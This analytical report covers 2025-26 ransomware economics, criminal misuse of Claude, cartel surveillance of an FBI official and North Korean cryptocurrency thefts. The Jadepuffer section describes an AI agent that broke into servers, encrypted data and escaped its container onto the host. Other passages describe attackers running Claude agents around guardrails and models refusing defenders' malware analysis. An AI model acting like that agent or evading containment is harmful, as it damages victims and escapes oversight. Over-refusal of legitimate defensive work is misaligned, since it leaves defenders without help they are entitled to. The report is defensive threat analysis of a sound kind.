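Access is the cheapest part of the ransomware business. Brokers who sell access to company networks received about $14 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026), and the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. An amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could buy access to two companies at the 2026 price. Most of what brokers sell at that price is of limited use, and access that gives control of a whole network still costs much more, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive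 Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) by Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis also found that ransom payments and new victims tend to rise in the 30 days after a surge in payments to brokers, so a surge could give defenders some warning.

### Payments and police pressure

Ransomware groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but their income was probably flat. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments in 2025, compared with $892 million the year before, and expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports a rate of 29%, down from 63% a year earlier.

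Such a steep fall in one year is somewhat suspect. Counts of attacks rely heavily on what the groups claim, and an incident response firm told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or other groups' victims. False claims inflate the number of attacks, which makes payment look rarer than it is.

Two other sources help to check the trend. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that 23% of clients of Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, paid in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says the rate had reached a new low by the second quarter of 2026. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the British security company Sophos, covers 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware.

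| Source | Victims it covers | Share who paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Victims worldwide, 2025 | 28% | $59,556 |
| Coveware | Its own clients, second quarter of 2026 | 15% where attackers only stole data | $150,000 across all cases |
| Sophos | Organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees that lost files to encryption, surveyed in early 2026 | 48% | $769,000 |

In the Sophos survey, the payment rate barely changed, from 49% to 48%. So victims who can't open their files seem to pay about as often as before, and much of the fall probably comes from victims of data theft and some false claims.

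Victims of data theft have good reason to refuse to pay. When police took down LockBit, then one of the biggest groups, in February 2024, they found that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but another criminal group was later found to have kept samples and the victims' names, according to Coveware.

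A few victims still pay very large sums. The average payment among Coveware's clients nearly tripled in a single quarter to $1.88 million, largely because a group called Silent Ransom had stolen confidential files from law firms. Its members phone employees and pose as technical support, and they have sometimes walked into an office and persuaded staff to give them a computer. RAND lists physical operations among the skills of an OC4 team, but less capable criminals can evidently carry out simple ones.

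Police pressure breaks up groups more reliably than it reduces attacks. LockBit fell from first place in 2024 to 35th in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*, but Qilin took over first place and named more than 40 victims in every month except January. Chainalysis cites a count of as many as 85 active groups, so closing one makes less difference to the total number of attacks. The security company NCC Group counted 894 new names on leak sites in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far that year.

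Some of the newer groups are very small. In October 2026 police shut down KillSec, which had carried out almost 1,000 attacks, and identified a 16-year-old as its main operator, according to Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*. At least half of the attacks succeeded, according to Reddick's *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (2026). Lone attackers were the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17%.

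Police have therefore turned to the suppliers that many groups share. In June 2026, the FBI, Europol and others closed AudiA6, a laundering service (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). In November, Europol and nine countries took down three malware networks that had given ransomware groups access to companies, and uncovered 6.4 million stolen credentials (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). These operations force groups that used these suppliers to find new ones, which takes time and money, but the high number of victims in 2026 suggests that most groups manage it.

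### What Anthropic has seen criminals do with Claude

Most of the public evidence on how criminals use AI comes from the companies that sell it. The largest study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the help the model gave and the actual or possible harm. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

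Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. Of the 832 attackers, 560 used it to help write malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues link the rise to more work inside networks. Looking up a victim's user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing attack tools became 12% less common. But the researchers call this shift subtle, and the most common techniques stayed nearly the same. They also accept that the share may have risen because Anthropic became better at spotting dangerous accounts. Attackers are probably using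 AI for riskier work, but the rise in scores may exaggerate the change.

Skill was a poor guide to risk. An attacker's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used had a similar correlation, 0.27. The typical account used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The highest-scoring attacker, behind a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30. That campaign was distinguished by software that let Claude carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person.

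Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several hackers whom the company suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, that attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

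These attackers all used ordinary Claude models with guardrails. Some ran their attacks using access keys stolen from victims, which made the activity look like the victim's own. The guardrails didn't stop the thefts, though Anthropic eventually banned the accounts. The company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics. Most of the techniques were familiar, but the amount of work would once have required a team. This supports the idea that AI reduces the labor an attack requires, though Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. Anthropic also says that people still choose the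 targets and decide how to make money from them, and that they directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

A developer also sees only the misuse of its own models. In *LLMs & Ransomware*, which predates most of these cases, SentinelLABS predicted that the most capable groups would move to open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can monitor them. If they do, Anthropic's evidence will increasingly come from attackers who are careless or who need a better model than they can run themselves.

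### Jadepuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the best-known case of AI-run ransomware, an attack observed by the cloud security company Sysdig. Sysdig considers it the first extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

The attacker entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The AI then searched for passwords and keys, and attacked a separate database server that its owner had left open to the internet. It logged in with the administrator's password, though Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. On this server it attacked Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The owner had changed Nacos's default security key, which has been public since 2020, and this blocked one line of attack. But the AI used its control of the database to add its own administrator account. It encrypted 1,342 settings, deleted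 the originals and left a ransom note.

The speed of the repairs is Sysdig's best evidence that no person was typing. When the new administrator account couldn't log in, the AI took 31 seconds to send 15 lines of corrected code. It sent more than 600 separate pieces of code in all, many with comments explaining why it had chosen a target.

The extortion itself failed. The AI displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so nobody could have restored the files even if the victim had paid. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a working address, and Sysdig couldn't tell whether the AI had made a mistake or the operator owned it. NCC Group's researchers think the attack may have been a proof of concept, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026).

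The same article reports that Jadepuffer returned to the Langflow server 17 days later with ransomware designed to encrypt AI models and training data. When its first attempt failed, it broke out of the container meant to isolate it and ran the ransomware on the host machine. Clark mentions text that someone had planted for the attacker to find, which suggests that the server was a decoy rather than one a careless owner had left open.

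Experts disagree about how much of this the AI did alone. *Beyond the Hype*, an article by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that a person still chose the target, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. NCC Group agrees about the target and the infrastructure. But a person could hardly have diagnosed and fixed the login problem in 31 seconds, so human oversight of every stage seems unlikely. Sysdig never saw the AI's instructions, so it can't say how much a person had decided beforehand. Most likely, someone picked the victim, perhaps supplied the password, and then left the AI to do the rest.

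### Whether access was ever the problem

RUSI's article also argues more broadly against the idea that AI will transform ransomware. The number of poorly protected companies is practically unlimited, so finding a way in has never held criminals back. Ransomware took off in the late 2010s using techniques that were nearly a decade old. It grew when criminals changed their business model and began attacking organizations that could afford large ransoms, dividing the work among specialists and collecting payment in cryptocurrency. On this view, an AI that finds thousands of new flaws gives criminals more ways in when they already have plenty.

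The low price of access supports this argument, as does the group Cl0p's attack through a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. Cl0p stole data from over a thousand victims at once, then showed signs of struggling to deal with so many. In Sophos' survey, the share of attacks that began with a software flaw fell from 32% to 18% in a year. Malicious email, phishing and stolen credentials were each more common, and none of them requires finding a flaw.

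But Cl0p's difficulty also suggests that AI would help groups with more victims than they can handle, by doing work they lack the people for. Stolen databases are often huge and in languages the criminals can't read. RUSI accepts that AI could help them find the most damaging documents, and describes a group called FulcrumSec that used a language model for this during a negotiation. Arete (2026), an American incident response firm, saw signs of more groups doing this in the first half of 2026. It doesn't seem to have persuaded more victims to pay yet, since the payment rate Coveware reported for data theft fell to 15% in the same period.

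RUSI also argues that criminals innovate only when their existing methods stop paying. This is plausible, but it makes the fall in payment rates less reassuring, because lower income gives criminals a reason to try something new. In *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), Coveware expects groups to shrink to save money and to return to encryption, which gets victims to pay more often. AI suits smaller groups because it replaces some of the people they would otherwise have to share the money with.

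The argument about access is also weaker for an individual company than for crime as a whole. Criminals may have plenty of victims and still leave a particular hospital alone because attacking it would take a skilled person two weeks. If AI cuts that to an afternoon, the hospital may become worth attacking. Anthropic expects this effect. Total payments could stay flat even as more small organizations are attacked. This is roughly what happened in 2025, although how much AI contributed is unknown.

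SentinelLABS describes AI as speeding up ransomware without transforming it. That description still fits the evidence on ransomware groups' earnings, but it fits how the work is done less well now that AI agents have carried out nearly all of a break-in that affected dozens of companies.

### Which victims hold out

Larger organizations do somewhat better at stopping an attack. In Sophos' survey, those with more than 3,000 employees stopped 46% of attacks before attackers could encrypt anything or make a demand, compared with 34% for those with 100 to 250. The survey leaves out smaller organizations, which probably do worse still. Even at the largest organizations, attackers encrypted data in 53% of cases, and they stole data more often than at smaller ones.

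Coveware finds that smaller companies are more exposed to attacks through unpatched flaws and poorly secured remote access, while large ones face more attackers who trick an employee or a help desk. Prompt patching therefore removes a good part of the danger for a small company, but it does little for a law firm whose receptionist lets in someone claiming to be from technical support.

Once inside a network, attackers spread from machine to machine in 76% of Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026. Segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in to one part doesn't give access to the rest, makes this harder and gives the security team more time to notice. Early detection seems to help. According to Sophos, attackers encrypted data in 50% of the cases where a firewall issued an alert beforehand and in 71% of those where it never did. Sophos sells firewalls, and organizations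 with a good firewall probably have other good defenses too, so the firewall may not account for the whole difference.

Defenders have improved most at recovery. Of the organizations that lost files to encryption, 66% restored them from backups, up from 54% a year earlier, and only 2% got nothing back. Recovery still cost an average of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. Attackers also target backups. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back, so companies need copies that an intruder can't reach or change.

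A company that patches quickly, segments its network and keeps such copies can probably survive most attempts by OC3 groups to lock its files, but it can't count on stopping them from stealing data. Almost anyone can break into a neglected server. Jadepuffer relied on old, well-documented weaknesses, and an AI agent can try thousands of those on thousands of servers for very little money.

### Whether refusals have hurt ransomware victims

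These accounts barely mention the defender's AI, and neither Clark nor Anthropic describes a victim of Jadepuffer or ShinyHunters whose AI refused to help. The victims in Sophos' survey most often blamed a lack of protection, security gaps and a shortage of staff, although the survey may not have asked about AI refusals. Companies also rarely publish details of how they responded to an attack, so a refusal could have delayed a victim's response by hours without any outsider hearing of it. Refusals are still a real risk, since guardrails did block responders at Hugging Face.

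Refusals would probably do the most damage when a victim without backups needs to analyze the ransomware for mistakes in its encryption. Criminals sometimes make such mistakes. Chainalysis gives the example of VolkLocker, whose weak design let some victims unlock their files for free. The AI models that Campbell and colleagues tested often refused to help analyze malware, and a delay of even a day could lead a hospital to pay the ransom.

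A small company is unlikely to apply for trusted access before it is attacked, but the incident response firm it hires could already have access, for instance through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Guru and colleagues describe. Such programs make little difference to the most neglected victims, who have nobody to watch for an attack, with or without AI.

Trusted access also gives criminals something to steal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its access keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted access programs.

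## Drug cartels

A drug cartel can credibly threaten to kill a company's system administrator, whereas a ransomware group can threaten to publish the company's files.

### What a cartel has that hackers lack

The two dominant Mexican cartels are the Sinaloa Cartel and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG). In 2024 the US Drug Enforcement Administration found that they control drug production sites and transport routes inside Mexico and smuggling corridors into the United States, according to Mexico News Daily's *DEA threat assessment finds Mexican cartel activity in every US state*. Territory gives a cartel somewhere to keep its people and equipment away from the police, which the extortion network in Ukraine lacked when police carried out their 66 searches.

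Cartels also buy industrial quantities of chemicals through Chinese organized crime groups for "superlabs" that make fentanyl and methamphetamine, according to The Cipher Brief's *Trump administration says narco trafficking is 1 threat*. These labs need chemists, and a cartel that can find and keep chemists could probably find and keep more hackers if it wanted them.

The cartels' wealth is hard to measure. A US official said, "We know the narcos have much more money than we do," in remarks that El Punto Crítico's *Despliegan grupos criminales mayor tecnología aérea* (2026) translated into Spanish. By "we," the official presumably meant the agencies that deal with cartels, since the claim can't be true of the US government as a whole.

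Cartels spend some of their money bribing the officials who are supposed to stop them. In 2023 a New York jury convicted Genaro García Luna, Mexico's security minister from 2006 to 2012, of taking millions of dollars in bribes from the Sinaloa Cartel. An official of that rank can give a cartel police information, so the cartel doesn't have to hack police computers to get it.

Cartels can threaten officials they can't bribe. In February 2026, after a military operation led to the death of CJNG's leader, the cartel killed at least 25 members of Mexico's National Guard, according to Reuters' *25 soldiers dead in attacks after Mexico cartel leader raid* (2026). That August, a car bomb with 200 kilograms of explosives injured 11 people outside a police station in the state of Zacatecas, and authorities blamed CJNG. Cartels use car bombs to intimidate rivals and officials, according to experts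 cited in Verza's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026).

### How the Sinaloa Cartel tracked an FBI official

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the Sinaloa Cartel's former leader, someone connected to the cartel contacted an FBI agent. This person said the cartel had hired a hacker who offered a menu of services for exploiting phones and other devices. The account became public in the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2025), the US Justice Department inspector general's review of how well the FBI protects its people from surveillance.

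The hacker watched who went in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain the phone's location and a record of its incoming and outgoing calls. The hacker also got into the city's camera system to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and killed some of them.

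Each part of this account depends on a different source. The cartel contact described the hacker and the phone data, the FBI described the use of the cameras, and the agent on the case described the killings. The public version of the audit doesn't name the dead or give their number. Lyngaas's *Mexican drug cartel used hacker to track FBI official* dates the hacking to "2018 or earlier" because the contact came forward in 2018. Still, the FBI gave the case to the auditors as a real example of harm, which it is unlikely to have done if it doubted the main facts.

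It isn't clear whether the hacker broke into the phone. One passage in the audit describes the hacker using the number to obtain records, while another refers to "compromising" the phone. Reuters changed the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025), which originally said "hacked phones". The difference matters for defense because phone companies also hold call records and location data. If the hacker got the data from a phone company, perhaps by bribing someone there, the cartel didn't need the kind of exploit that spyware vendors sell to governments, and hardening the official's phone wouldn't have protected the data.

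The hacking alone looks like the work of one capable professional, which RAND would class as OC2. But the cartel combined it with street surveillance and killers, a mix of spying and physical operations that RAND expects only at OC4.

Criminals don't always need a hacker. The audit also describes the head of an organized crime family who suspected an employee of informing for the FBI and searched the call logs on the employee's phone for numbers that might belong to law enforcement.

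### What the inspector general found about the FBI's response

The FBI calls this threat "ubiquitous technical surveillance", meaning the mass collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or places. Some FBI and CIA officials described it as "existential". Yet in December 2022, four years after the cartel contact came forward, inspector general Michael Horowitz found the FBI's response "disjointed and inconsistent".

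The FBI's director then rated the threat a top-level risk and set up a "Red Team" of senior executives to find the agency's weaknesses and plan how to fix them. The counterintelligence division had already done much of this work. Its review, *Anatomy of a Case*, traced how surveillance could expose a typical investigation. The division had shared the review with few people because it was sensitive, and the office leading the Red Team had never heard of it. After seeing it, the team decided to look at broad gaps in policy and training instead. Auditors later asked for the team's analysis and received one page.

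The FBI later explained that the page was only an outline. In February 2025 it gave the auditors a spreadsheet that listed, for each weakness in *Anatomy of a Case*, either a planned fix or the FBI's decision to accept the risk. The spreadsheet answered one of the main criticisms, but the plan was still a draft when Horowitz published the audit that June.

It was also unclear who would take charge in an emergency. The FBI replied that its deputy director had the authority but it hadn't assigned any one executive to handle such incidents. All employees now take a 45-minute awareness course every two years. The advanced courses are optional and have few places. The FBI's intelligence directorate asked for extra money for them in two successive budget requests but didn't get it.

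Horowitz recommended that the FBI include every known weakness in its final plan, finish its wider strategy, establish who is in charge, and look for ways to expand the advanced training. The FBI neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to take corrective action. The inspector general's office has since started a similar audit of the whole Justice Department.

A less restricted AI wouldn't have solved these problems. The FBI already had a detailed list of its weaknesses but lacked someone with the authority and money to act on it.

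### Drones, and the evidence on AI

Cartels now also use drones to watch officials. ODNI's *Use of UAS by FTO Designated Mexico Based Cartels*, a US intelligence assessment, found that in early 2025 several cartels were making hundreds of drone flights a day, mostly to observe border authorities. In *Cartel drone ops on the U.S.-Mexico border ‘get more creative every day’* (Vincent, 2026), a spokeswoman for the US military's border task force said that cartels use drones to learn the movements and routines of troops and officials. The task force refused to give figures, so outsiders can't check how fast the problem is growing.

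Armed drones are less common but well documented. In August 2024, Mexico's army admitted for the first time that bombs dropped from cartel drones had killed soldiers (ABC News, *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*). In April 2025, Mexican authorities seized 2,889 drone munitions in one operation in Sinaloa (Armament Research Services, *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions*). That October, three drones carrying explosives packed with nails hit a state prosecutor's office in Baja California (KEDT, 2026).

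Researchers at NCITE, an American counterterrorism research center, counted 221 cartel attacks involving drones from 2020 to 2025. That is about 13% of all drone attacks by groups the US has designated as foreign terrorist organizations (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The count surely misses some attacks, but it suggests that cartels make about as many drone flights in a day as they made drone attacks in those six years.

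All these attacks were in Mexico. The intelligence assessment found no known cartel drone attacks inside the United States and said cartels would likely avoid provoking American law enforcement, according to WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities. The assessment also mentions what it calls an uncorroborated report that cartel leaders had authorized drone attacks on personnel.

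Cartels improve their drone operations by recruiting veterans and seeking military training. Ukraine's counterintelligence service investigated cartel members who had joined the country's foreign legion under false identities to learn to fly drones, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Cartels are Adopting Drone Tactics from Ukraine* (2026). El Universal's *Informe en EU advierte sobre avance de los cárteles* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article about an internal US assessment, reports that cartels also use money and coercion to recruit veterans of that war, mainly Colombians. Cartels are also studying alternative radio frequencies to get around jammers, according to Cuarto Poder's *Advierten avance de cárteles en manejo de drones*. A Mexican official said that at least one cartel owns drones that can carry 68 kilograms. American commanders credit laser weapons with shooting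 down 11 cartel-linked drones, few compared with hundreds of flights a day, though the border task force also uses jammers.

The evidence that cartels use AI is less direct. In his 2022 memo to the FBI, Horowitz wrote that advances in data mining and facial recognition had made it "easier than ever" for criminal networks, among others, to identify FBI personnel. Facial recognition is a form of AI, but the memo's published text doesn't name a cartel that has used it. The effort to recruit trained drone pilots suggests that cartels still depend on human skill to fly drones.

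The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that swarms of cartel drones could threaten border patrols and bases. *On the Horizon*, a study published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, predicts that AI-assisted targeting will make drone attacks more precise, though it is about terrorists, not cartels. But Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones now and in the future* points out that criminals can do without precise targeting, because a cheap drone can crash into an official's car. AI might help cartels more against jamming than with targeting, since a drone that steers itself doesn't need the radio link that a jammer blocks.

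### What AI can do against bribes and threats

Suppose a cartel bribes or threatens a phone company clerk into looking up an official's location. The clerk logs in with a valid password, and the system works as intended. There is no software flaw to patch and no malware to analyze, so the abilities that distinguish the strongest restricted models help little.

AI can still help catch the clerk. It could compare every lookup with the reason for it and flag any that no customer request explains. The warning comes too late if the cartel only wants last month's calls, but following someone for weeks takes repeated lookups, which an early alert could cut short. Guardrails probably wouldn't block this, since the models Campbell and colleagues tested never refused to read logs.

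Vetting works better against bribes than against threats. An AI model that checks an applicant's finances and connections might find large debts or a relative in the drug trade, but it can't predict that a cartel will threaten an honest employee's children two years later. That employee needs a safe way to report the threat and an employer who will protect the family.

Companies can also limit what one employee can access alone, for instance by requiring a second employee to approve any search for sensitive records. If a cartel can corrupt one in ten of the employees it approaches, and the two employees decide independently, its chance of corrupting both is one in a hundred. Threats weaken this protection, because an employee who gives in can tell the cartel who the other employee is and where that person lives. Even then, the cartel has to expose itself to more people, any of whom might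 go to the police. An ordinary commercial AI model should be able to help find employees who have access they never use, since this is routine work.

Guardrails could matter more if the FBI wanted to test its own exposure. It might give an AI model an official's phone records, travel bookings and camera footage, and ask whom the official has been meeting. This resembles what the cartel's hacker did, and a commercial model might refuse because the request looks like stalking. Campbell and colleagues tested only cybersecurity requests, so their refusal rates don't cover this kind of request. The FBI could probably get around a refusal by arranging special access or running an open-weight model itself.

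### Whether AI multiplies coercion

AI would arguably help a cartel more than the defenders. The hacker in Mexico City had to pick out one official and follow them from camera to camera. With facial recognition and enough footage, a cartel could try to follow everyone who leaves the embassy and list everyone they meet. Most criminals would have little use for such a list, but a cartel can send someone after each person on it. An open-weight model without guardrails wouldn't refuse to help with the analysis.

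It may not take much data, either. The audit cites a 2015 finding by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers, who could identify a payment card's owner 90% of the time from four transactions in supposedly anonymous records.

But the audit doesn't mention the cartel using any AI to find and kill people in 2018. Access to phone data and the city's cameras made the killings possible, and without it even an unrestricted model would have had much less to analyze. In *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*, Schneier concludes that whoever builds a surveillance system can't control who will use it. If US intelligence is right that cartels want to avoid provoking a response, they also have reasons to limit their violence, at least against Americans.

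The case therefore supports the narrower claim that surveillance data lets a cartel identify whom to threaten or kill. AI would probably let a cartel with this data trace more people, but we can't estimate how many more from this case.

This makes it more urgent to restrict who can search cameras and phone records, and to delete old data sooner. In Mexico City, the city and the phone companies make those decisions. The FBI can only change how its own people behave, for example by teaching them to meet sources without being tracked there by cameras or phone signals. Its advanced courses are supposed to teach these skills but still have too few places.

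## North Korea, a small state that steals

Unlike the Sinaloa Cartel, which had to hire its hacker from outside, North Korea trains thousands of its own. They steal money for a government that United Nations sanctions have largely cut off from legal trade.

### How a poor country built a hacking force

Most of the hackers work under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency that North Korea formed in 2009, according to Kudelski Security. The government has since decided to merge its satellite, cyber and human intelligence into a single bureau. The American think tank FDD (2025) thinks the merger may give the hackers better tools and more help from spies.

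TraderTraitor is the unit that steals the most cryptocurrency. It grew out of APT38, the group that robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and split into several units after that success, according to Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*.

Defectors describe schools that pick out children with a talent for mathematics and send the best to elite universities to learn programming. South Korean intelligence put North Korea's cyber force at about 8,400 people in 2024. RAND repeats an estimate that the force costs $400 million to $800 million a year. That estimate is based on a defector's claim from about a decade ago that hacking takes 10% to 20% of the military budget. The range implies a military budget of $4 billion, which is itself a guess, so the estimate is reliable to little more than an order of magnitude.

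Outsiders can measure the income better because cryptocurrency transfers are public. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from Chainalysis, as reported by The Record. The 2025 figure is the US State Department's, from Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), and the latest is from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Chainalysis and TRM Labs are both cryptocurrency-tracing companies.

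| Year | Cryptocurrency stolen | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $660.5 million | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | US State Department |
| 2026, to October 30 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

The estimates are reasonably consistent. According to VOA, a group of 11 governments that monitors the sanctions estimated a total of at least $2.8 billion from January 2024 to September 2025, and the table gives a similar sum for that period.

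But the growth is unsteady because it depends on a few very large thefts. Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, lost $6.36 billion in one theft in October 2026. Without it, North Korea would have taken about $1 billion in 2026, less than the year before. TRM Labs counts 100 thefts since 2017, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. Most attempts by North Korea's hackers bring in little or nothing, and a rare success pays for years of failures.

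### Bybit and its supplier

Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, lost nearly $1.5 billion in ether on February 21, 2025. The following week, the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*.

Bybit kept this money in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline, and several people had to approve every transfer. The hackers got around both protections by attacking Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to prepare transfers. They took over a Safe developer's computer and changed the code of Safe's website in a way that affected only Bybit. Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the hackers control of the wallet.

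Requiring several approvals did nothing here, because everyone who approved the transfer was relying on the same altered website.

The thieves moved at least $160 million through laundering channels in the first two days and converted most of the ether into bitcoin within two weeks. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said investigators had frozen less than 4% of the money and lost track of about 28%. They could still trace the rest, but being able to trace money doesn't mean they can recover it.

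TraderTraitor had attacked through a supplier before. In 2024 it stole about 48.2 billion yen from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, according to the National Police Agency's *Alert*, issued jointly with American agencies. Particle News reports that a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn got an employee of Ginco, the supplier, to run malicious code disguised as a job test. The hackers entered Ginco's systems with that employee's credentials and later tampered with a genuine DMM transaction.

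### Five months inside Binance

The Binance theft began in June 2026, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a tampered copy. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

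In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance Heist* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account in which a fake recruiter held a live video interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos to win the engineer's trust. A fake chief executive then assigned a coding test that contained malware, and the engineer ran it on a work computer. Binance's security software missed the malware. People who are secretly job-hunting also have a reason not to ask their employer's security team whether a coding test is safe.

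On October 20 the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers. The first transactions took almost $400 million. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but the hackers then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin and made about 50 more transactions. Most of the theft took around 20 minutes.

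*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year. If no other attempt succeeded, Binance stopped about 98% of them and still suffered the largest theft in the industry's history. North Korea denies any part in the theft, and Kim Yo Jong, speaking for the government, called the accusation "absurd".

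It would be hard to rate this operation below OC4 on RAND's scale, if only because the hackers had a state's protection throughout and a laundering network ready at the end. The break-in itself seems to have taken less capability than that, since nothing in Binance's account of it required an expensive zero-day.

### Why investigators froze so much more this time

By November 23, American authorities had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion of the Binance money, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46% of the total, compared with less than 4% for Bybit two months after its theft.

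Most of the difference comes from what the thieves took, though investigators and exchanges also responded quickly. Much of Binance's loss was in stablecoins, which are dollar-backed tokens issued by a company that can block any wallet holding them. Tether, the largest issuer, froze its first $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and its competitor Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which cites TRM Labs. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so nobody could do the same for Bybit. A thief who can swap stablecoins for ether in less than 37 minutes would avoid most of these freezes, so TraderTraitor has a strong incentive to get faster.

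Frozen money also still has to be returned to its owner. On December 2, Binance got back $28 million, less than half a percent of what it lost. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) calls this the first major recovery, though the Justice Department has gone to court over another $1.1 billion.

The thieves moved the rest through about 12,000 wallets within days, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. An exchange that checks a wallet only once against a list of suspicious addresses will miss this, because a wallet that passes can receive stolen money later that day. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, thinks the thieves used ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent.

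Barnhart adds that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so the launderers bear the risk of any later freeze. If so, tracing hurts North Korea mainly by lowering the price that launderers will pay next time. It may already be having that effect, since Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack on November 22. Whoever owned it was either having trouble cashing out or in no hurry to do so.

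### Workers under false names

North Korea also earns money by sending thousands of men with software training to China, Russia and elsewhere, where they use American identities to get remote jobs at American and European companies. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* estimates that the scheme earned $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the scheme's activity doubled in 2025.

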